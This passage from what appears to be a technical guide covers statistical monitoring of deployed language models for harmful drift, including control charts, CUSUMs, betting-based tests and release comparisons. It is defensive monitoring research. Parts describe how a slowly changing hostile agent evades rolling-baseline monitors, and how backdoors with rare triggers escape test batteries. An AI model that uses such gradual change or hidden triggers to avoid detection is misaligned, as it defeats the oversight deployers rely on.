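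The theory also supplies a cautious threshold. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, gives it as $\log\gamma$ on the scale of the logarithm above. For about one false alarm a year, this is 5.9, or 8.3 on the scale of failures. A CUSUM with that threshold is certain to meet the target, but its false alarms would be roughly five years apart, because the sum usually jumps well past the threshold when it crosses. The delay at 4% would be about four and a half days. A deployer that wants one false alarm a year can calculate or simulate the run lengths and lower the threshold from 8.3 to 6.

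A CUSUM tuned to detect one shift can be slow to detect another. If the rate rises only to 2.5%, the assistant averages 5 failures a day, which is below the reference value, so the sum keeps falling back to zero and the chart raises an alarm only after a chance run of high counts. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to decide when an AI agent should retire a stored shortcut, cites a warning that a badly tuned chart's detection delay can exceed the time between its false alarms. The deployer welcomes a slow response at 2.5% because that rate is within the specification.

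### Acceptance control charts

The *acceptance control chart*, which R. A. Freund published in 1957, starts from the specification limit. The charts described so far don't use that limit directly, although the deployer chose the bad rate to match it. Freund's chart lets the average move within a permitted zone and raises an alarm only when the average gets too near the limit. Of the classical tools, it comes closest to addressing the problem of letting harmless updates pass.

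The ISO standard *Acceptance control charts* (1993) illustrates the idea with a die that stamps machine parts. Each batch of metal has a different hardness, so the average shifts whenever a new batch arrives, and the die slowly wears down. Correcting for every shift would waste money, but the factory needs to know when the die must be repaired. Successive versions of a model are like the batches, because each may show a slightly different level of a behaviour without doing any harm.

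The design needs two levels and two risks:

- The *acceptable process level*, or APL, is the worst average that the watcher wants to accept almost always. The chart may reject it with probability $\alpha$.
- The *rejectable process level*, or RPL, is an average that the watcher wants to reject almost always. The chart may accept it with probability $\beta$.

Between the two lies an indifference zone, where either decision is tolerable. If $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ are the points on the bell curve that cut off those risks (1.645 for 5%), and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one measurement, then the sample size and the alarm line are

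$$n = \left(\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\text{RPL}-\text{APL}}\right)^2, \qquad \text{ACL} = \text{APL} + \frac{z_\alpha}{z_\alpha+z_\beta}(\text{RPL}-\text{APL})$$

A narrower indifference zone therefore requires a larger sample. ISO extends the method to failure rates by setting the two levels to an acceptable and a rejectable share of failures. The standard deviation then depends on the rate, so $(z_\alpha+z_\beta)\sigma$ becomes $z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$.

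Suppose the deployer will accept any version with a failure rate up to 2.5% and wants to reject one at 4%, with both risks of error set at 5%. By the formula, this takes 1,491 answers, slightly more than a week's testing. With one week's 1,400 answers, the alarm line is at 45 failures, or 3.2%. A model at 2.5% sets off the alarm in just over 5% of weeks, and a model at 4% fails to set it off in just over 5%. A model at 3%, in the indifference zone, sets it off in about a third of weeks. An update that raises the assistant's failure rate from 2.0% to 2.3% would almost always pass, as the deployer wants.

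The same design doesn't work with only one day's answers. To catch 95% of days at the 4% limit, the chart would have to raise an alarm at 4 or more failures, but a model at the acceptable level of 2.5% would then set off a false alarm on about 74% of days. ISO's *Control charts* (2020) restricts the method to processes with high capability, meaning those with plenty of room between their normal variation and the limit. A deployer can create that room by testing the model more.

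Waiting a week is too slow for a serious failure, so the deployer should also keep a daily chart running. It could also build the permitted zone into a CUSUM by setting $p_0$ to 2.5% instead of 2%. The reference value rises to 6.39, and a threshold of 12.2 keeps false alarms at least a year apart on average, even for a model that stays at 2.5%. The chart then takes about eight days to detect a model at 4%. *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) studies a related problem that reverses the usual approach. The user first fixes how quickly an alarm must follow at one given bad level, then makes false alarms as rare as possible. This suits a deployer who knows its limit better than the next version's normal rate.

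An acceptance chart gives no warning of an unexplained shift inside the zone. ISO notes that users of the chart can still look for the causes of such shifts. They should do so if someone may have tampered with the model.

### Finding the date of a change

Once an alarm has gone off, the deployer will want to know when the rate changed, because the date may match an entry in the provider's changelog. This is an *offline* problem, since all the data are already there. *Change-point analysis* tries every possible date $\tau$ and measures how much better two rates explain the counts than one:

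$$G(\tau) = \ell(1,\tau) + \ell(\tau+1,T) - \ell(1,T)$$

Here $\ell(a,b)$ is the log-likelihood of the counts from day $a$ to day $b$ under the single rate that fits them best. The estimated date is the $\tau$ with the largest $G$.

Suppose the assistant had 80 failures in the first 20 days of a month and 80 in the last 10, so the rate went from 2% to 4%. For a split after day 20, $G$ is 9.7, which means the counts are about 16,000 times more likely under two rates than under one. That figure overstates the evidence, because the analyst picked the best of 29 possible dates. For a fair comparison, the analyst can shuffle the days many times and find the largest $G$ each time. Around the true date, moving the split by one day typically makes the counts four or five times less likely, so the deployer can usually date a change of this size to within a few days.

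A plot can give a quick estimate of when a change happened. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, plots the running sum of deviations from a target of 50. The line stays near zero for seven samples and starts to climb at the eighth, where the average increased. The last day a CUSUM was at zero is also a reasonable guess at the last day before the change.

The date narrows down the possible causes but doesn't identify the cause. If the provider changed the model on the same day the deployer changed its system prompt, the counts can't be used to separate the effects of the two changes.

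### Drift detectors from machine learning

Machine-learning engineers have their own detectors for *concept drift*, which happens when the data change but the model stays the same. For example, a spam filter gets worse as spammers change their wording. Two of these detectors are widely used.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), published by João Gama and colleagues in 2004, tracks a model's error rate $p_i$ over all $i$ answers so far, along with its standard deviation $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It stores the values from when $p_i+s_i$ was lowest as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$. It gives a warning when $p_i+s_i$ reaches $p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$ and declares drift at $p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$. The engineer starts saving new examples at the warning and retrains the model on them when DDM declares drift.

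DDM detects changes more slowly as its history grows, because it averages each new answer with all the earlier ones. If the assistant's rate rises from 2% to 4% after 100 stable days, DDM takes roughly 11 days to detect the change, compared with about 20 days after a stable year.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this by discarding old data. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and tries each way of cutting it into an older part with $n_0$ results and a newer part with $n_1$. If the two averages differ by more than a bound, ADWIN drops the older part. In its simplest form the bound is

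$$\epsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}$$

where $n$ is the length of the window and $\delta$ the accepted risk of a false alarm. The bound holds for any results between 0 and 1, and this generality makes it weak for rare failures. With $\delta$ at 5% and a stable year behind it, the simple form would need more than four months of answers to confirm a rise from 2% to 4%. Practical versions take the observed variance into account and are much faster.

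These tools were designed to detect changes in the data a fixed model receives, but when they monitor a language model, the test battery stays fixed and the model changes. The arithmetic still works because the input is a stream of zeros and ones in both cases, but the response has to be different. An engineer whose spam filter has drifted can retrain it and discard the old data, while a deployer whose assistant has drifted needs the old data as a standard for comparison. Once ADWIN drops the older part of its window, the higher failure rate becomes the new baseline, which is acceptable for a spam filter but dangerous for a safety behaviour.

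Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes that many more things can drift in a deployed language model than in the classical setting, including the documents it retrieves and its refusal policy.

### When days, charts and users are not what the formulas assume

**Correlated results** are the most common problem. If a busy server, a different machine or a scorer whose strictness varies from day to day affects all of one day's answers, daily counts vary more than the formulas allow for. Suppose the assistant's failure rate is 1.5% on half of all days and 2.5% on the other half, at random. The average is still 2%, but the daily alarm at 11 failures gives a false alarm every 156 days on average instead of every 395. If the bad days come in blocks, the CUSUM is affected more, because it adds them up.

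A fixed battery can also produce the opposite error. If the same 4 prompts fail every day and the other 196 never do, the daily count doesn't vary, and limits that assume independent answers with equal chances of failure are far too wide. A fifth failure would then mean something had changed. The baseline phase should therefore measure the actual spread of daily counts and compare it with the spread the formula predicts.

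The statistician Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent results (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025, *Change, dependence, and discovery*). But using the method requires knowing how each result depends on earlier ones, and the guarantees hold only in the limit of very rare false alarms. Polunchenko and colleagues warn that with dependent data even the average run length may describe the false-alarm risk poorly, because evenly spread alarms can have the same average as sudden clusters separated by long gaps.

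Running many charts at once produces more false alarms. A deployer with twenty daily charts can keep false alarms about seven months apart by raising each chart's alarm threshold from 11 failures to 13, but a rise in the failure rate to 4% then takes 17 days to detect instead of 5.6. A CUSUM gives the same protection with much less added delay, which is a good reason to prefer it when watching many behaviours. Raising its threshold from 6 to about 10.2 makes false alarms twenty times rarer and adds only about two days to the detection delay, because the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows in proportion to it.

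**Changing users** can move a chart based on live traffic. Suppose an assistant fails on 5% of hard requests and 1% of easy ones, and a quarter of requests are hard. Its overall failure rate is 2%. If a news story makes three quarters of requests hard, the rate rises to 4% with no change in the model. Separate charts for hard and easy requests would stay flat, as would results on a fixed battery of tests. Comparing the battery with live traffic can therefore help find the cause. If both failure rates rise, the model or something around it has probably changed. If only the traffic rate rises, a change in users is the more likely explanation, unless the model has got worse at something the battery doesn't cover. Either way, more people are getting harmful help, and the deployer may need stronger safeguards.

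### Resetting the baseline

After an accepted update, the old control limits may no longer describe the model, and the watcher has to decide whether to collect a new baseline. This takes days or weeks, during which the chart cannot detect drift. If a provider ships an update every week and a baseline takes ten days, no baseline would ever be finished. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that this problem is partly unavoidable. Its method needs no separate baseline phase, because it compares a range estimated forwards from the first result with one estimated backwards from the latest, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. But it still needs enough results from before the change. If the change comes right after the first result, no method can realistically detect it, since all the data might come from one unchanged process.

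Keeping the same baseline forever causes a different problem, which Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied by simulation in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*. They set up five AI agents, each a language model with its own memory, that taught one another the answers to 50 questions. Ten of the answers changed over time, as answers about the weather or a share price would, so the agents had to keep learning. Helm and colleagues reduced the group's state to a single number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart.

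The chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned when its baseline was fixed early in the run. Switching to a rolling baseline of the latest 200 steps largely stopped them. The researchers then made one agent turn hostile and give a planted answer up to 75% of the time. The chart detected this change when it took place over 10 steps. When the change was spread over 800 steps, the control limits shifted along with the agent's behaviour and the chart rarely raised an alarm, although the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level than after the sudden attack.

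After a lasting shift, a rolling window of $w$ checks fills up with shifted results, and from then on the chance of an alarm is only the ordinary false-alarm rate. A watcher who misses the change during those $w$ checks therefore won't catch it later. A CUSUM has the same problem if its reference comes from recent data. Helm and colleagues prove that a slow enough attack can evade any such chart, though the proof assumes that results are independent, and those in their own simulation aren't. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow adversary.

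The deployer has an easier problem than Helm and colleagues because it has a specification limit. Helm and colleagues could not say which values of their measure were bad, so they could only compare new values with past ones. The deployer knows that 4% is too much, whatever the model did last month, so it can run two charts. The first compares each version with its own recent record and restarts after every accepted update, so that it detects unexplained changes. The second has a fixed zone, such as the acceptance chart with its levels at 2.5% and 4%, and is never reset for an update. Small accepted changes can accumulate without showing on the first chart, but the second will show their combined effect. Neither chart will detect a slow change in a behaviour that the battery doesn't test.

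### Trials on language models and agents

Many companies already monitor their AI products, mostly with simpler methods. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), the most widespread practice is to score outputs, often using another language model as the judge. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) finds that commercial tools have converged on two measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous scores and the Population Stability Index for categories. Both compare one period's results with those from a reference period. When applied to each period separately, they don't accumulate weak evidence over time as a CUSUM does.

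*Learning to Detect Shifts* also argues that classical CUSUM thresholds suit AI outputs badly, because calculating them requires a simple or known distribution, which free text lacks. This objection is strong for charts of raw text but weaker for a test battery in which a scorer marks each answer pass or fail, although results from different days may still be correlated. Anytime-valid tests, whose guarantees hold however often someone checks the results, need fewer assumptions.

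*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the most discouraging trial, which looked for declining quality within long conversations. The detectors were tuned on GPT-4o mini and applied unchanged to two other models. In the time allowed, a CUSUM caught 6 of 18 deteriorating conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler rule, which compared a different score with a baseline, caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 of 12 stable conversations with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma.

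The researchers designed the conversations to contain only the planned decline, so a contaminated baseline doesn't explain these results. Ordinary conversations would be even harder to monitor, because their decline began at the first turn and the baseline period already contained it. One monitor also needed so many turns to start that it could not raise an alarm until turn 40, six turns after the first planned change. A daily battery with fresh conversations avoids the decline within a conversation, but the failure to transfer suggests that a deployer should recalculate its thresholds for each model.

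*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUMs to track how surprising a working agent's behaviour looks compared with healthy runs, in order to step in before a task fails. This catches a single run going wrong, but detecting an update that makes every run slightly worse would require a chart across many runs.

Evidence from real deployments is still missing. Xie argues for charting refusals, calibration and safety in deployed models, and suggests that an alarm should lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature, but offers no data from a running product. Helm and colleagues used simulations and, to save money, replaced the language model with a simple stand-in for their repeated trials. To judge these charts properly, a provider or deployer would have to run them through about a year of dated updates and publish every alarm, which updates caused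 real harm, and how many days passed before anyone noticed. No one appears to have published such a record for an alignment behaviour. The run lengths in this example are calculated for an idealised model, so a deployer should check them against its own null tests before relying on them.

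## Tests that ignore changes within a set tolerance

A control chart or a CUSUM keeps false alarms far apart on average, but it will eventually raise one even if the model never changes. An *anytime-valid test* limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5%, however often someone checks the results. Some of these tests also ignore changes within a set tolerance, written ε.

### Why repeated checking breaks ordinary tests

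An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tester fixes the number of answers in advance and tests them once. Someone monitoring a model usually collects more answers each day and retests the whole set, and each retest adds another chance of a false alarm. For a standard two-sided test on an unchanged model, testing ten times at evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%, and testing a hundred times raises it to about 37%. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test will eventually raise a false alarm on an endless stream of data.

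Statisticians have known since at least the 1940s that repeatedly testing data as they arrive makes false alarms more likely. Francis Anscombe called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion", and it is still common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. Li tried a common way of monitoring an AI scorer, which repeats a test on a rolling window of recent results after every new observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

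Dividing the permitted 5% among the looks restores the guarantee but makes real changes harder to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a rule that halves the allowance at each look. The estimates became so conservative that collecting more data no longer made them more precise.

### Testing by betting

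*Testing by betting* avoids the problem by treating evidence as money. A bettor starts with one unit and bets on each result before seeing it, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the null hypothesis is true. No strategy can then be expected to make money, so a large gain is evidence that the null hypothesis is false. If $W_t$ is the bettor's wealth after $t$ results, a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 gives

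$$P(W_t \geq 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \leq \alpha$$

whenever the null hypothesis is true. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. The bound covers every moment at once, so the tester can check after each answer and stop or continue for any reason.

Suppose the deployer in the running example, whose assistant gives harmful help on 2% of test prompts, is willing to tolerate a rate of up to 3%. The null hypothesis is that the rate is at most $\mu$ = 0.03. Let $Z$ be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, show that the bettor may multiply the wealth by

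$$1 + \lambda(Z - \mu)$$

for any $\lambda$ from 0 to $1/\mu$. With $\lambda$ at about 1.03, each harmful answer doubles the wealth and each harmless one reduces it by 3.1%. At a true rate of 3%, the average factor is 0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 0.969, which is 1.

A normal day with 4 harmful answers out of 200 reduces the wealth from 1 to 0.03. A day with 12 raises it from 1 to 11, and a second such day would raise it to about 120, so the alarm would sound during the second day.

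This bet size suits a rate of 6%. At 4%, the bettor would slowly lose money even though the null hypothesis is false. Practical tests therefore adjust $\lambda$ as they go, using only earlier answers so that each bet is fixed before the next result is known.

### A tolerance for worse results only

Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted an alarm that responds to harmful changes and ignores benign ones. Their test tracks *risk*, the average of a loss that measures how bad each result is. For the deployer, the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, so the risk is the failure rate. The null hypothesis is that risk has not risen by more than ε:

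$$H_0: R_{\text{now}} \leq R_{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon$$

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose the tolerance and a loss with a fixed minimum and maximum.
2. Score a reference sample and calculate an upper confidence bound $U$ on the reference risk.
3. After each new result, calculate a lower bound $L_t$ on the current risk. These bounds form a *confidence sequence*, which means that all of them hold at once with the stated probability.
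4. Raise an alarm if $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

Betting can also supply the lower bound, which is the lowest rate that a bettor has not yet won enough money to reject. If $U$ and the sequence of lower bounds each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Using bounds on both sides makes the test cautious. If the deployer's reference sample has 28 harmful answers out of 1,400 (2%), $U$ is about 2.9%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm sounds only when $L_t$ exceeds 3.9%, although the null hypothesis allows only 3%. Ten times as many reference answers would lower the alarm threshold to about 3.2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed threshold in place of the reference, so the deployer could sound the alarm when $L_t$ exceeds the 4% specification limit.

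Their experiments show why ignoring benign changes is useful. They gave an image classifier distorted pictures of handwritten digits and set the tolerance at a ten-point rise in errors. Only one distortion, which shifted and warped the digits, consistently triggered the alarm, though it arguably looked the mildest. In another experiment, fog over photographs was consistently harmful only at its most severe level. A test for any change would probably have flagged all of these distortions.

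### Using the test on a changed model

Like DDM and ADWIN, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test was designed for a fixed model that receives changing data. It uses only the model's losses, so it also works when the model changes. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) explicitly extends this approach to classifiers that keep adapting to new data. Its null hypothesis compares the average risk of the successive versions with the risk of the original model.

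The test can measure an update's effect only if the old and new versions get prompts from the same set and the scorer's error rates stay the same. The prompts should preferably be in random order, because if the deployer always sends the hardest ones first, the early results will look like a decline.

The results must also be independent, as with standard control charts. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that when a model adapts to its data, the scores a monitor receives can become more dependent on one another.

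The deployer should also restart the test at every known update, because the test tracks average risk since it began. If the risk jumped to 6% after thirty days at 2%, the average would take another 27 days to reach 3.9%. The simple bettor would also react slowly, because a month of good days would reduce its wealth to almost nothing, and winning it back at a 6% failure rate would take about six weeks.

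Silent updates have no known date, so the deployer could start a new test every day and respond to the first alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the guarantee then applies to the average time between false alarms, as with a control chart. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the guaranteed average is only 20 days. To guarantee an average of a year, the risk per test would have to be 1 in 365.

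### Testing with few labels or none

The test needs a *label* for every result, meaning a judgement of whether the answer was right or harmful. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces labels with a second model that predicts from each input whether the main model will make a large error. The researchers used labelled data to choose a cut-off that separated large errors from small ones, then tracked how many new inputs had predictions above it.

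On US census data from different states and years, their method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The original test detected 1% when it was applied directly to the predicted errors. The guarantee assumes that false flags do not become more common after the shift. A false flag is a case where the second model predicts a large error but the real error is small.

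This version is unsuitable for detecting model updates because the error predictor sees only the inputs. If the model changes but the prompts don't, the predictions stay the same. Schirmer and colleagues instead use the deployed model's uncertainty, which an update can affect. But they have to assume that uncertainty still separates good results from bad ones after an update, and this assumption could fail if the update makes the model confidently harmful.

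Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep a few true labels. An AI labeller judges many results, and the true labels correct its bias. In the simplest form, the estimated risk is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde\ell_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - \tilde\ell_i)$$

where $\tilde\ell$ is the loss according to the AI labeller and $\ell$ is the true loss. The first sum covers $N$ results without true labels, and the second covers $n$ results with both kinds. The estimate is right on average however bad the labeller is, though a bad labeller makes it noisier.

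Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one true label and fifteen AI labels at each step. From step 200 they added questions that the model could not answer, and its average risk crossed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, while the original test, which used only the true labels, raised one at about step 530. Better labellers led to earlier alarms, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small Qwen model.

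The gain was modest, and the questions changed while the model stayed fixed. But this version is well suited to updates if people label a random sample of the current model's answers, because their labels correct for changes in the scorer and reveal changes in the model.

### A tolerance for change in any direction

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test specifically for changed language models. A scorer gives each answer a number from 0 to 1 for one behaviour, such as toxicity. If $P_M$ is the distribution of scores for the old version and $P_{M'}$ the distribution for the new one, the null hypothesis is

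$$H_0: D(P_M, P_{M'}) \leq \varepsilon$$

The distance $D$ comes from a family of small neural networks, each of which turns a score into a number $\phi$ between $-q$ and $q$, where $q$ is less than one half. $D$ is the largest gap between the two versions' average $\phi$ that any network in the family can produce. The test runs as follows:

1. Send the same prompt to both versions and score the answers, giving $b$ for the old version and $b'$ for the new one.
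2. Multiply the bettor's wealth by the betting score:

$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

3. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$.
4. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and go to the next prompt.

Dividing by $e^{\varepsilon}$ sets the tolerance to ε. If the distance is at most ε, the average betting score is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which is never above 1, so the bettor cannot expect to make money.

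Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. They ran the test 48 times per version, with up to 2,000 prompts a run and a 5% limit on false alarms. The test detected the change in almost 80% of runs even for the versions closest to the original. False alarms stayed below 5% in null tests of the original models with up to 4,000 prompts.

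They also repeated an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, after every batch of answers. It gave false alarms in 2 of 24 runs on two of the three models, while their own test gave one false alarm on one model. There were too few runs to show a difference, so the main reason to prefer the betting approach here is its mathematical guarantee.

For the tests with a tolerance, they measured how far a change they considered acceptable moved the scores, and used that distance as ε.

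| Behaviour and original model | Tolerance | Model compared with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama 3 8B | 0.0038, from changing the sampling settings | Five versions fine-tuned on ordinary tasks | Alarms for all five, with up to 4,000 prompts per run |
| Translation, Llama 3 8B | 0.0072, from adding examples to the prompt | Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model | Alarms in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts |
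| Translation, Llama 3 70B | 0.0604, from adding examples to the prompt | Aya-23-35B | No alarm in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts |

Surprisingly, all five ordinary fine-tunes in the toxicity experiment were more toxic on average than the original model. The most toxic one was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it scored higher than an "uncensored" Llama model deliberately trained to refuse less. This may be partly because refusing less and writing offensive text are different behaviours.

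In the translation results, the tolerance depended heavily on the model used to set it. Adding examples to the prompt raised the 8B model's score only from 0.168 to 0.177 on a 0-to-1 scale of translation quality. The 70B model's score rose from 0.079 to 0.121, so the same procedure produced a tolerance about eight times as large. The test did not flag Aya-23-35B, even though its score of 0.123 was 55% above that of the 70B model without examples. With a tolerance that wide, the test could also miss a serious decline.

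The estimated distance also depends partly on how many answers went into the estimate. For the more heavily altered toxicity models, it kept rising as the network trained on more answers, even after the network had used the whole dataset. A deployer therefore can't simply copy a figure such as 0.0038 to another behaviour.

### Direction and rare failures

Aya-23-8B scored 0.297 on translation, far above Llama's 0.168. The test was right to raise an alarm, because its null hypothesis allowed only a small change in either direction, but nobody would want to block such an improvement. With a pass-or-fail score, the distance is $2q$ times the size of the change in the failure rate, so a fall from 2% to 0.5% gives the same distance as a rise from 2% to 3.5%.

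Richter's test can also miss changes in rare failures. Even when the distance exceeds ε, there may be no network that makes the bettor's wealth grow in the long run, although Richter and colleagues argue that there is one. Suppose ε is 0.01, which is about one percentage point when $q$ is close to one half, and the assistant's failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%. If the two versions fail independently, the best possible bet gains about 0.35% per prompt, but dividing by $e^{0.01}$ takes away 1%. The wealth therefore shrinks and the alarm will probably never sound, even though the change is twice the tolerance.

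A deployer with a pass-or-fail score can avoid both problems by applying Ramdas and Wang's bet to the difference between the versions. The factor becomes

$$1 + \lambda(b' - b - \varepsilon)$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If the failure rate has fallen, or risen by no more than ε, the bettor cannot expect to gain. If it has risen by more, a small enough $\lambda$ makes money in the long run. For the rise from 2% to 4%, the best $\lambda$ would take about 3,400 prompts to reach a wealth of 20, or 17 days at 200 prompts a day. That is slow, but the alarm does eventually sound.

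A one-sided test like this, or Podkopaev and Ramdas's, requires people to agree on what counts as worse. That is easy for help with fraud but harder for stricter refusals. A test based on distance doesn't require this agreement, and it can detect changes that an average hides. In an example from Richter and colleagues, two sets of scores have the same average and spread, but about 16% of the scores in one set are below a safety threshold and none in the other are. A one-sided test would detect this difference only if someone had chosen the share of scores below the threshold as the loss.

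The one-sided test is the better alarm for any behaviour with a specification limit. A distance test is more useful for flagging that the answers need a closer look, particularly when nobody has yet decided which changes would be harmful.

### Backdoors and several behaviours at once

Neither kind of test is likely to detect a *backdoor*, which makes a model behave normally until a particular phrase or situation triggers different behaviour. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the backdoor won't affect the scores, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't help. Richter and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A tolerance makes backdoors even harder to detect. If one prompt in a thousand contained the trigger and the model failed on every such prompt, the overall failure rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, well within a one-point tolerance.

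Splitting the battery helps with less extreme cases. Li monitored an AI product for a small drop in quality on a single topic, with a tolerance of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. One test across all topics never detected the drop, but separate tests for each topic could. Certificates that limit change outside a declared region, covered later, are based on what an update was supposed to affect.

Separate tests for several behaviours, like separate charts, each need a higher alarm threshold. With twenty behaviours and a 5% overall risk of a false alarm, each bettor's wealth must reach 400, instead of the 20 needed for one behaviour. A successful bettor's wealth grows exponentially, so the higher threshold only roughly doubles the time to an alarm.

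Choosing the tolerances is difficult. Richter's test can combine several behaviours into one distance with a single ε, but then a serious change in one behaviour could stay within ε if the others didn't change. For separate tolerances, Richter and colleagues suggest running parallel tests as a stopgap, but they don't say how to choose each ε. Li used a tolerance of 0.05 for every quality score and topic to absorb noise in the baseline. The same tolerance for harmful help would let the deployer's rate rise from 2% to 7% without failing the test.

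The expected-harm calculation can give each behaviour its own ε, but it treats the behaviours as separate. An assistant could become slightly more flattering, slightly less accurate and slightly more willing to help with fraud, with each change just inside its tolerance. The test would not flag the update, even if the changes together did more harm than the deployer would accept.

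## Comparing the old and new versions before switching

A deployer that pins a snapshot can usually test a new version before switching to it. While both versions are available, it can send them the same prompts and collect as many answers as it is willing to pay for. It has to decide what the test should show.

### Different, equivalent or no worse

Let $d$ be the new version's rate of harmful answers minus the old version's, and let $M$ be the largest change the deployer will accept. A release test can be built around one of three null hypotheses:

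- In a *difference test*, the null hypothesis is $d = 0$. Rejecting it shows that the versions differ.
- In an *equivalence test*, the null hypothesis is that $d$ is at least $M$ in one direction or the other. Rejecting it shows that the versions are nearly the same.
- In a *non-inferiority test*, the null hypothesis is $d \geq M$. Rejecting it shows that the new version is no worse than the margin allows, though it may be much better.

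Equivalence and non-inferiority tests treat the new version as unacceptable until the data show otherwise. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the non-inferiority test when the new model has another advantage, such as lower cost, and only needs to avoid being meaningfully worse.

The deployer in the running example has an assistant that gives harmful help on 2% of test prompts and a limit of 4%, so its margin can be at most 2 percentage points. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the old and new rates, a non-inferiority test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of passing the new version when the number of independent prompts per version is

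$$n = (1.645 + 0.84)^2\ \frac{r_0(1-r_0) + r_1(1-r_1)}{(M-d)^2}$$

If both versions are at 2%, the deployer needs about 600 prompts. If the new version is better, at 1%, about 200 are enough. If it is at 3%, which is still acceptable, the deployer needs about 3,000, because only one point of the margin is left. A version exactly at 4% passes about 5% of the time, however many prompts the deployer uses.

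The usual equivalence test consists of *two one-sided tests*, each at the 5% level. One checks that $d$ is above $-M$ and the other that it is below $M$, and both must succeed. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for $d$ lies between $-M$ and $M$. If both versions show the behaviour 2% of the time, the test needs about 840 prompts per version. Equivalence is the right standard for a change that should not affect behaviour, such as new serving software, or for a behaviour that can be too frequent or too rare.

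The table applies all three tests to four possible results, with a margin of 2 points.

| Harmful answers, old and new | 90% interval for the change, in points | Different? | Equivalent? | No worse than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 of 600 | −1.3 to +1.3 | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| 12 and 18 of 600 | −0.5 to +2.5 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| 12 and 1 of 600 | −2.8 to −0.9 | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
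| 200 and 250 of 10,000 | +0.2 to +0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With 10,000 prompts, the difference test flags a rise of half a percentage point that the deployer would accept. If the old version fails 12 of 600 prompts and the new one fails 18, the same test finds no significant difference, although the failure rate may have risen by more than the deployer would accept.

### Why "no significant regression" is weak evidence

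Suppose an update triples the assistant's harmful rate, from 2% to 6%. If the deployer tests each version on 50 prompts, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, will detect a significant increase only about 8% of the time. The deployer could truthfully report "no significant regression" for a version that is worse by 4 percentage points, twice the margin. The new version would not pass a non-inferiority test on the same 50 prompts, because even if it gave no harmful answers, its true rate could be as high as 5.8%.

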